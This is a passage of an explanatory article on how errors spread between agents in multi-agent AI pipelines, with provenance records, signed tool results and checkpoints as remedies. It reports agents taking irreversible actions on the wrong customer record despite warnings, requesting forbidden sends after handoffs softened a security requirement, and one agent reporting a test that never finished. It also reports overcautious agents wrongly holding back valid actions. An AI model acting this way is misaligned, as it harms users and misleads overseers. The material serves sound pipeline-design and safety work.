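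Standard quality scores didn't reveal the added diagnoses, so an operator who monitored only average quality would have missed them. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons using two kinds of score, similarity to the clinician's own summary and ratings by a language model. Two comparisons showed a statistically detectable difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both differences were tiny.

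### AI summaries that pile up in the record

Liu and colleagues also tested records that contained AI-written text but no planted falsehood. A model summarized the earlier notes, and the researchers inserted these summaries until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text copied from earlier notes, or generic boilerplate, at the same points.

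The AI summaries made the reader's output slightly worse. When they filled half the record, the output's rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on the five-point scale than with copied snippets, and 0.43 lower than with boilerplate. When they filled a quarter, all seven readers tested wrote text that overlapped less with the clinician's summary than when the record contained copied text. The effect was about half the ordinary variation between two runs on the same record.

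In a further control, the researchers had the model reword the copied notes while keeping their content, and this made almost no difference. The harm therefore came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. Which model wrote the summaries also made little difference, since Qwen's output suffered about as much from its own summaries as the main reader's output did.

When the record included AI summaries, the main reader's output was longer and made more claims that the clinician's version lacked, but the share of claims that contradicted the clinician barely changed. Some of the extra claims may well have been true. A minor detail may look important enough to include when several summaries repeat it, similar to the effect of copying in human notes, but the study did not test this explanation.

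### When the agent has nothing to check against

Liu's readers had the whole record, which did not support the added diagnosis. Many agents in a pipeline have only the previous agent's message. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by showing or hiding the original problem.

One study built a four-step pipeline (extract, set up, compute, format) and gave it 120 arithmetic word problems. It inserted a false calculation and a wrong answer into the first step's output, then varied how many of the three later steps could see the original problem. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy after the fault was about 21% when no later step saw the problem and 60% when all three did. Accuracy also rose with the other three models.

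Longer prompts don't explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, the improvement largely disappeared, and it returned gradually as they revealed more words. Passing along the output of every earlier step didn't substitute for the problem, because those outputs already contained the fault.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspecting agent to look for mistakes. An inspector that saw the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points compared with one that didn't. With the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem never changed whether an answer was right. With Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the accuracy of a pipeline with no injected fault by 19 and 13 points. An inspector without evidence can do harm because its instructions still ask it to produce something.

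These were small models running without step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages won't carry over to current systems. The agents may also have solved each problem again instead of examining the faulty message. That works for correcting arithmetic, but a later step can't recalculate what a ferry company spent.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search tool returns only the first match. If everything the agent can read is the same whether one or two reservations match, then until it asks a question, it must cancel equally often in both cases. A warning in the prompt can make it cancel less often, but it will hold back just as much when only one reservation matches.

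Likewise, in the ferry pipeline, telling the calculating agent to be sceptical would make it question the true figure as often as the false one if both looked equally plausible.

Better models can't get around this limit by reasoning harder. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, whose lookup tool returned only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The agents got the false claim that this was the right customer from ordinary software that was working as written.

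### Seeing a warning and acting anyway

Zhao and colleagues also varied how clearly the search tool revealed a second matching record. They tested 36 older agents, plus Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 16 kinds of request, each ending in an irreversible action such as a cancellation. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without first asking the user.

| What the search returns | Older agents | Newest models |
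|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count showing two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The count and the full listing both show that two records match, but the older agents acted far more often when they saw only the count. Most could report the number correctly when asked separately, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Many mentioned the count in their reasoning, so they had noticed the second record and acted anyway.

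When shown only the count, most of the older agents opened the second record in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely acted after opening it, but acted in about three-quarters of the runs where they didn't open it. The agents chose whether to look, so this doesn't prove that looking caused the restraint. Changing the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, provides stronger evidence. At low effort, it opened the second record in under 10% of runs. At high effort, it opened the record in over 90% and acted in under 5%, while still acting nearly every time when only one record existed.

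Instructing the agents to do only what the user's words authorised also worked. With that instruction, the older agents acted after a count 9% of the time, down from 54%. But it also made them hold back more often when there was only one record, a wrongful rejection that a test without controls would miss.

The newest models opened the second record every time the tool gave a count, which is good evidence that current models can re-examine a claim when something prompts them to. They do less well when the hint is less obvious. They acted in 38% to 81% of runs when the warning that the tool returns only one match appeared in the tool's description instead of its result.

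In the simulated shop, even the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. In ten of those cases they had asked the user something, but the answer could not be used to tell the two customers apart.

### False statements from the user

A user's request can also contain a false premise. Zhao and colleagues had users ask an agent to delete a folder and tell it "It is empty", when the folder's record showed one item. Among 27 older agents that usually acted when the statement was true, agents deleted the folder or took a similar action in 28% of runs when it was false. Without the statement, they acted on the same non-empty records in 67% of runs.

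Stating the false claim made the agents safer. It apparently gave them something to compare with the record, and they were about three times as likely to look at the contents. When the claim was true, they also acted more often than when the user said nothing (95% versus 83%). The newest models never acted on the false claim.

The older agents handled a similar statement about reservations much worse. When the user added "There is only one" and the search returned two matches, 18 agents acted in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the statement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were about to change but trusted claims about other records. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks differed in several ways. Still, it suggests that a handoff should state the assumptions behind a request, since an agent can check a written claim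 such as "the folder is empty" against a record more easily than an unstated assumption.

### Errors in the model's own work

The tests so far concern claims from outside the agent. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat the same error differently when it appears to be their own. The error, a wrong answer or faulty calculation, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued.

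Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own output ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its success rate when an error comes from itself instead of the user. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%, so their success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. This figure is not the share of all errors they missed.

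The models could often have fixed the error but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The cause seems to be the training data, which rarely shows anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 examples, many of which included such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or negative blind spot. A negative one means they did slightly better with their own errors. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot of between −5% and 11% on the three problem sets. The reasoning models Tsui tested date from 2025, but current leading models also reason before answering, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor guide to them.

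### What the blind spot predicts at a handoff

Tsui suggests that a handoff could help with the blind spot, because the second agent would treat the mistake as someone else's. The benefit is probably small, however.

The models in the experiment always had the original question, so they could work out the answer again, which a downstream agent often can't do. The injected errors also made the gap look larger than it is for natural mistakes. When Tsui showed models, as outside input, errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the *MASIF* study, other agents downstream repaired very few errors, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the blind spot would predict.

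*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests this more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The last column, F1, combines the other two into a single score, where 100 is perfect.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
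|---|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, also sees the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session. It was not clearly better than a single review in the original session, and it found slightly fewer of the planted errors. So a second review is better done in a new session, but the study doesn't show that a model reviews other people's work better than its own.

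An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over the single review, but it tested only the first of three runs. In the second run, the single review scored higher. Song excluded the third run of single reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, so nobody could confirm that the model had written them. With that run included, the new session's average advantage would have been statistically significant. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English. The scoring compared keywords with a Korean answer list, so the language difference could have favoured either side.

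The weak result is compatible with Tsui's findings. Opus 4.6 is much newer than the models with large blind spots. Song also asked for a review in every condition, whereas Tsui didn't ask the model to check anything, and asking for a review may work like adding "Wait".

A new session also uses the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on one model tend to share its blind spots and biases, which makes them less able to correct one another. A reviewer that starts in a new session can avoid the influence of the earlier conversation, but it may still misread a badly converted table as the first agent did.

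### Earlier errors that lead to new ones

An uncorrected mistake can also make the same model more likely to make another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

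Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The model got credit for updating its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop came from new mistakes, not old ones carried forward. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained errors.

This means that e, the chance of spoiling a correct input in the earlier two-rate model of pipeline error, isn't constant. With a correction rate of 20%, an increase in e from 5% to 10% would raise the maximum share of wrong claims from 20% to 33%.

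Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning rarely referred to previous answers. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier history helped more than asking them to verify their answers. But Sinha and colleagues used a task in which past answers were of little use apart from the latest total, and an agent that must remember what it did can't simply discard its history.

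The experiment used a model's own past answers, so it doesn't show that errors in another agent's messages would have the same effect. An engineer could test this by attributing the same history to another agent.

### A teammate's wrong answer

Rodrigues's tests involved this kind of outside error. A planner agent, a booking agent and an advisor agent planned a trip, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some runs the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything the other two wrote.

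The first version of the study reported that sharing messages raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, apparently because the wrong destination spread through the team. Rodrigues later suspected that the scoring had counted agents as hallucinating when they only reported the booking agent's mistake. The original outputs no longer existed, so the new analysis used 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment. Three language models labelled each fact as wrongly asserted, attributed to another source, correctly asserted or absent.

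When Claude Haiku 4.5 agents shared messages, the rate at which their outputs mentioned wrong values rose by 20 percentage points, but the rate at which they asserted those values did not rise. After the planner and advisor had seen the wrong destination, 49 of their 50 outputs attributed it to somebody else and one gave the right destination. None of the 50 adopted the wrong destination, compared with two of 40 from Llama-3.3-70B agents.

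Sharing messages also seemed to help the agent that started with the error. The Haiku booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its outputs when it worked alone. When it could see the other agents' messages, it did so in 80% of its outputs and reported a conflict in the other 20%.

A later test with Claude Opus 5.5 agents had similar results. The share of facts asserted wrongly fell from 15.6% without messages to 1.8% with them, while the share mentioned wrongly, including attributions, rose from 34.5% to 57.3%. If only mentions had been counted, communication would have seemed to make these agents much less reliable.

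No human has checked the labels, and all the judges in the Opus test were also Claude models. Results for Haiku varied somewhat with the judge and the wording of its instructions, and a few versions showed a small rise in wrong assertions. The agents' prompts included requests to point out discrepancies, but in a further test without those requests, Haiku agents still reported the conflict.

The planner and advisor did well partly because their own task description named the right destination, so they could check the booking agent's claim against it. Even so, one planner's output included the line "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)". This was labeled an attribution, but a later step that copied only the city name would turn it into an inherited error.

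## Keeping the source and verification status attached to a claim

A label such as "(per Booking Agent)" protects the next agent only while it stays with the claim, and agents tend to drop such labels in ordinary handoffs.

### What a later agent needs to know

To re-examine a claim, a downstream agent needs the claim's source, the exact passage or tool result behind it, the steps that changed it, and a note of any check, including its date and what the claim was checked against. In the ferry pipeline, the first agent passed on only "maintenance spending: £4.0m in 2023, £5.2m in 2024". It could instead have passed on the 2024 figure in a record like this one.

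| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | Maintenance spending in 2024 was £5.2m |
| Source | Annual report 2024, page 41, maintenance table |
| Supporting passage | Row "Maintenance", column "2024 budget", value 5.2 |
| Changes | Extracting agent turned a table cell into a sentence |
| Verification status | Not checked |
| As of | Publication of the report, March 2025 |

This record exposes the error because the column heading contradicts the claim, but only if the passage is accurate. A model that misread the heading might well repeat the mistake in the record, so software should copy the passage from the original file and store a location that a later agent can open.

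Suppose the next steps summarise this in one line. If they start from the plain text, the line might be "Maintenance costs rose 30% to £5.2m in 2024", which shows neither the source nor that a check is missing. If they start from the record, the agent that calculates the 30% rise would create a second record for it, with the two yearly figures as inputs and the status "arithmetic recalculated, inputs not checked". The summary could then keep the same wording and add the second record's identifier, so a reviewer could trace the 30% to the £5.2 million and then to the budget column.

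The word "checked" would be misleading here because the arithmetic is right but the input is wrong. A calculated claim is no better verified than its least verified input. When the reviewing agent approves a claim, it should also record what it did and did not check, for example "figures agree with one another, report not opened".

### Doubts that disappear when notes get shorter

Agents on long tasks condense what they have learned into short notes, usually called memory, and the words that express doubt are easy to cut. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested which ways of writing a doubt survive this condensing. Each of 60 claims appeared in two forms, one with the source and certainty in brackets after the claim and one with them on separate lines labeled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then had to condense eight notes, one containing the claim, into 25 or 12 words. A second model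 saw only the result and judged whether the claim appeared as fact, with its doubt, or not at all.

The doubt survived in 30.3% of trials with labels and 14.4% with brackets on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Haiku with 25 words, the bracketed claim appeared as plain fact in 28% of trials, compared with 11% for the labelled one. In most of the remaining trials the claim disappeared altogether, which is safer than keeping it without its doubt.

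After publishing a prediction, Kwon repeated the Haiku test on 60 new claims and found nearly the same gap (28.6% versus 13.1%). This was sensible because an earlier set of ten claims had shown no clear effect.

Padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence made it the longest version but preserved no more doubt. Full sentences ("This came from Y. It is Z.") did about as well as labels and beat brackets by roughly 19 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. The main advantage of labels is that an ordinary program can check whether the fields are present, whereas a hedge in prose can take many forms.

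Restoring qualifiers after a model has dropped them may not work. Kwon had the model try this in a pilot with ten notes. It restored qualifiers in eight, but an automatic check showed no improvement in the final result for any of those eight. Kwon also read the notes by hand and found that the next compression had removed all four qualifiers restored in brackets, but only one of the four restored as labelled lines.

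These limits were extremely tight, and Kwon found little difference at looser ones. The models are also old, and Claude models did the judging. But the models still dropped the doubt in 44% to 70% of trials with the better format, so a builder shouldn't rely on wording alone when space is short. Kwon didn't test storing the records outside the text that the model condenses, as in the ferry example, but this avoids the problem as long as the identifiers survive.

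### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can also weaken an upstream finding while still mentioning its topic. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary meant for an outside vendor. A reviewing agent finds that the summary lacks security approval, so nobody may send it yet. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executing agent notes the missing approval and asks to send the summary anyway.

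Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model set-ups, all on invented office tasks. They varied how the handoff came about. The reviewing agent identified the requirement correctly every time, and the executing agent saw the handoff but not the underlying policy.

| Kind of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
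| Several rounds of compression that keep the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| A plan comes first, then the requirement | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of ordinary compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The conditions were designed to make the requirement hard to preserve, so the middle column doesn't show how often everyday handoffs weaken a requirement. A smaller comparison, with 48 episodes per condition, comes closer to showing this. A light, one-step summary weakened the requirement in 25% of cases and led to no forbidden actions, while a normal two-step handoff weakened it in every case and led to forbidden actions in 54.2%.

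The last column also depends on the executing agent's instructions, which were to trust the handoff and not stop for mere caveats. A more cautious agent would have stopped more often. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never requested a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning requested one in 58.3% of episodes.

Sun and colleagues tested a repair on 64 damaged handoffs, giving each to two executing agents. Without the repair, the agents recognised the requirement in only 6.2% of runs, and 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden request. After the researchers restored the stop instruction, the missing condition, the person responsible and the safe alternative, the agents recognised the requirement in 99.2% of runs, and none ended in a forbidden request.

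The stop instruction seems to matter most. In a related test with newly generated handoffs, restoring that instruction alone reduced forbidden requests from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. A handoff should therefore include the instruction "do not send until security approves" rather than only "security approval is missing", which leaves the next agent to infer that it should wait.

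Telling the executing agent to check for authorisation also worked, reducing forbidden requests to 1.6%. But the handoff was still damaged, so another agent that read it without that instruction could make the original mistake. Testing only the final action would not reveal the damage.

### Four ways to record where a claim came from

The methods below run from weakest to strongest, though the strongest applies to the fewest kinds of claim. A pipeline can combine them.

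| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in the text | Which source the writer named | A little extra text | The source may not support the claim, and later steps drop or misplace citations |
| Fields bound to each claim | The source, status and date that a step entered | A fixed format that every step must keep | An agent can enter something false |
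| Dependency graph | Which earlier outputs and steps a claim depends on | A log of every step's inputs and outputs | A link doesn't show that the input supports the output |
| Signed tool results | That a service outside the agent's control recorded an event | A separate service and larger messages | The event may be out of date or beside the point |

### Citations in text

The page cited for a claim often doesn't support it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) had 14 models write research reports, then fetched the pages they cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited statements. Checking only that a link opens and its page looks relevant would therefore miss many unsupported statements.

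When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining more pages.

The scoring is strict. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant the source to cover, and it counts a statement as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. Newer models may also do better.

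Other tests give very different figures. *DeepResearch Bench* puts citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The best system on a different benchmark reached only 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions, systems and rules for what counts as support, so a builder can't assume that any of these figures applies to their own pipeline.

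*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations go wrong between agents in three open-source research systems. In each system, searching agents pass material to researching agents, and an orchestrating agent produces the final report. Citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Unlike Onweller's measure, recall also counts a missing citation as a failure.

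The study compared sampled sentences from each agent with that agent's input and sorted the mistakes into four kinds. An agent could state something its input didn't support, rely on input that had no citation, drop the citations from cited input, or keep too few of them. Some of MS-Agent's final reports cited internal notes by number, but readers can't open those notes.

Agents that extracted or summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled output, compared with 47% to 71% for the researching agents, which combined several sources into notes. This supports passing on short extracts from each source alongside any summary.

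Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researching agents' notes in AI-Q with extracts from the pages they cited. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrating agent not to use uncited information worked equally well, at 69.6%. Both gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

The study attributes 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrating agent. However, the tracing method works backward from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it can miss an earlier agent's mistake behind the same sentence. The upstream agents' true share may be higher.

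Even a citation that supports its claim may misreport where the claim came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that many claims get their support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a search result the agent never cited. A model can also answer from what it learned in training and attach a source afterwards. *Cited but Unused* (2026) presents a detector for this kind of misreporting, but its developers consider it too inaccurate to deploy.

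### Fields bound to each claim

Separate fields avoid some of these problems because each claim has its own source and status, so nobody has to guess which sentences a citation covers. They add little text. Kwon's labelled notes averaged 115 characters and the bracketed ones 103. A program can also apply simple rules, such as rejecting a record with an empty source field when the original names a speaker.

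One source field isn't enough when sources disagree. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. Putting both into one field recreated the kind of compressed clause that the format was supposed to avoid, and brackets sometimes worked better. A record that allows several sources, each marked as supporting or contradicting the claim, would probably fix this, but Kwon hasn't tested it.

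A more serious weakness is that an agent can enter anything in a field. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from there. A false "verified" could therefore do more harm than no status. The step that made a claim should be able to enter its source, but only the checkpoint that checked the claim should be able to mark it as verified.

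### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph links the records to show what each claim was built from. The usual vocabulary for this is PROV, a standard from the web consortium W3C, which has three main types of item. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a figure. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is responsible for an activity or an entity and can be a person as well as software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

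Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, lists the relations between them, including "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was attributed to". In the ferry pipeline, the extraction activity used the annual report and generated the £5.2 million figure. The 30% rise was derived from that figure and the one for 2023. The explanation about the ageing fleet would link to the 30% rise but not to any document about ships, so a reviewer could see that no evidence supported it.

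PROV can also describe the records themselves. It treats a named set of provenance descriptions, called a *bundle*, as an entity that can have its own provenance. A pipeline can use a bundle to note which program wrote a set of records, and therefore whether an agent could have altered them. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to workflows that AI agents direct.

The graph is most reliable when the software around the agents builds it by logging what each step reads and writes. That log shows what a step had available, which may be far more than it used. If an agent opens 50 files and writes one sentence, the log links the sentence to all 50. Asking the agent which files it relied on gives a shorter list, but that list may be wrong, as citations often are.

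A link also doesn't mean that the evidence supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, points out that PROV has no direct way to express "supports" or "contradicts", because these relations depend on comparing the contents of the evidence and the claim. The £5.2 million figure was derived from the annual report, so a standard PROV graph of the ferry pipeline would be accurate even though the figure is wrong. The graph is still useful, partly because it shows which later claims need correcting once someone finds the error.

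### Tool results that the agent cannot alter

When an agent reports that a test passed, the methods described so far mostly preserve the agent's own claim. Ghosh (2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages in *PCM*, a protocol in which a separate service, the *signer*, keeps the evidence.

1. Before each tool call, the agent contacts the signer, which records a decision to allow or refuse it in a log. The agent can't write to this log or read the signer's keys.
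2. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. The agent may run other calls itself, but the signer marks their results as self-reported.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log entries behind each claim, and the signer adds a digital signature that would reveal any later change.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the entries, then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never count as proven.

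The last rule would have helped in the HyperAgent run, where an agent reported a test that had never finished. The protocol also accepts only commands that start a recognised testing program, so a home-made script would probably not have counted as a test.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real tool runs, 712 of which were false. The receiver rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver using plain Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents, would have accepted all 712, because it has no way to check what the sender did.

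All ten accepted messages made claims that had been true but no longer were. In five, tests had passed but then failed after the code changed. In the other five, the agent had written a file and later overwritten it. A receiver can limit this by refusing old evidence, or by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with that of the copy it is about to use.

Ghosh devised both the protocol and the categories of false message, and used an earlier version of the benchmark to find and fix faults. In that version, the receiver accepted 23 of 687 false messages. The final rate of 1.4% shows that the protocol handles the listed cases well, but other kinds could get through more often.

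The receiver marked 76 of the honest senders' 78 claims as proven. The other two concerned web requests that reached the server but got a "not found" reply, which the protocol wrongly treats as a failure to reach the server.

A message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for the log to update. For most builders, running the signer on a separate account or machine will be the larger burden, but the separation is needed because anyone who controls the signer can forge everything.

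The biggest limitation is that the first version covers only whether tests passed, whether a person approved something, whether a request reached a server, and whether a file was written. It could prove that an agent had saved an extract from the ferry company's report, but not that the £5.2 million in the extract had been spent. Even "tests passed" means only that a particular command finished successfully, and the tests may not have covered the code in question.

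### A valid signature on a wrong requirement

Signing a statement protects it from later changes, so it also preserves any error already there. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Signed but Not Safe* with artificial office requests that each contained two mandatory requirements. An orchestrating agent extracted each requirement as an exact quotation and a rule that a program could evaluate. Software signed the list of extracted requirements, and a program checked the final decision against it. A decision counted as unsafe if the system carried it out and it broke either of the user's original requirements.

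The researchers altered the list as it passed between agents. Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed one, because the system stopped when the signature didn't match. In another test, they added a misleading line to the request before the orchestrating agent read it.

| Model | Structured handoff, no interference | Signed list, no interference | Signed list, misleading line added before signing |
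|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Each figure is the share of runs with unsafe decisions. Every unsafe decision in the last column came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it.

The runs without interference are more relevant to accidental errors. In these runs, signed lists helped Qwen3-8B a lot, but mostly by making the system refuse to act, which it did 39.6% of the time. The other two models did slightly worse with signed lists because the checking program enforced requirements that the orchestrating agent had extracted incorrectly. Each did worse by only three runs out of 36, which could be chance. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct signed list, it made no unsafe decisions.

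The software had already discarded any requirement whose quotation didn't appear word for word in the request. This stopped the agent from inventing quotations, but it could still misinterpret real ones, and Qwen3-8B often mistook a preference for a mandatory requirement. The ferry agent similarly misinterpreted a number that did appear in the report.

Chen and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs with extra checks before signing, such as whether the list covered every "must" in the request. These checks would have blocked every unsafe decision in the last column, but also 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. The researchers wrote some of the word lists while looking at the misleading lines, so the checks would probably catch fewer errors elsewhere.

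### Several citations with one origin

A claim with three sources looks better supported than a claim with one, but all three may repeat the same original. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each independent report multiplies the odds in its favour by four. One report raises its probability to 80%, and three independent reports raise it to about 98%. If the second and third reports only copy the first, the probability should stay at 80%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this kind of mistake and finds that counting reports instead of separate origins can make confidence badly wrong.

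Some models treat copies of a claim as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, so the reports were almost the only evidence available. Two smaller models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even with a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, so it is worth telling a capable model when sources share an origin. The experimenters supplied that information, but in a pipeline someone has to find it out first.

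Adding agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers. The agents had drawn the same unverified connection between items in the feed, so their agreement added no evidence. The study suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

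*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a practical way to count a claim's origins. Its instructions for judging sources are to trace each citation back to an "evidence root", the place where the support for the claim originally comes from. Two sites that republish one press release share a root, as do two searches of the same dataset. Two reporters who each gathered their own facts about an event count as separate roots, and an article that only summarises other outlets adds no root.

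By this rule, the extracting agent's message, the draft and the approved briefing in the ferry pipeline count as one source for the £5.2 million figure. Having a second agent read the report may not add another source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents with the same model, document collection or upstream tool may add much less independent information than their number suggests. If both agents read the same scrambled text conversion, they could each make the same mistake. The record for each claim should therefore name the annual report, the converted file and the program that produced that file.

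## Choosing where to check and what to check against

A record can show that nobody has checked a claim, but finding out whether the claim is true takes a checkpoint. Whoever designs one has five decisions to make. For the ferry pipeline, sensible answers might be:

1. *Which claims to check.* The maintenance figures, because the growth rate and the explanation both depend on them.
2. *At which handoff.* Between the extracting agent and the calculating agent, while the figures still look as they do in the annual report.
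3. *Against what evidence.* The table in the report, with its column headings.
4. *By what checker.* A program that reads the table, and a language model to judge whether "2024 budget" means the same as "spending in 2024".
5. *What happens on failure.* The program inserts the figure from the right column, or stops the briefing if it can't find one.

A good choice later in the list can't make up for a bad one earlier. For example, even an excellent checker can verify little of the finished briefing if it can't open the annual report.

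### What a check is worth

Suppose a step passes on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. It catches 40 errors, misses 10 and flags 19 true claims, so about a third of its 59 flags are mistaken. Among the 941 unflagged claims, the error rate is 1.1%, down from 5% before the check.

The same check does much worse on a more accurate step. If only five of the 1,000 claims were wrong, it would catch four of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

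The value of a check also depends on what an error costs. Suppose each claim leads to one action, the check costs £5, and holding an action back costs £50 in delay. Without the check, the average cost per action is 5% of the damage a wrong action does. With the check, it is 1% of that damage (for the 10 missed errors), plus £5 for the check and about £3 for holding back flagged actions. Checking is therefore cheaper once a wrong action costs more than about £200. Above about £4,200, holding back every action or finding a better check is cheaper.

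*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds generally for a check that is imperfect but not too burdensome: as the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting to checking to declining. For example, an agent can reasonably use a customer's address it stored 60 days ago to send printed documents without checking it, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. A reliability score for the address can't determine on its own whether to check, because the address is the same in both cases.

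They also built a program that runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does. They tested it on 640 simulated cases, many of which involved a remembered fact that had changed. Harmful outcomes fell from 68.8% with no checking to 28.0% when the agent checked everything and 7.0% with the selective program. The selective program also spent 38% less on checks than checking everything. But it let only 44% of actions go ahead, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything, so it was safer partly because it declined to act more often.

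### Early checks and end checks

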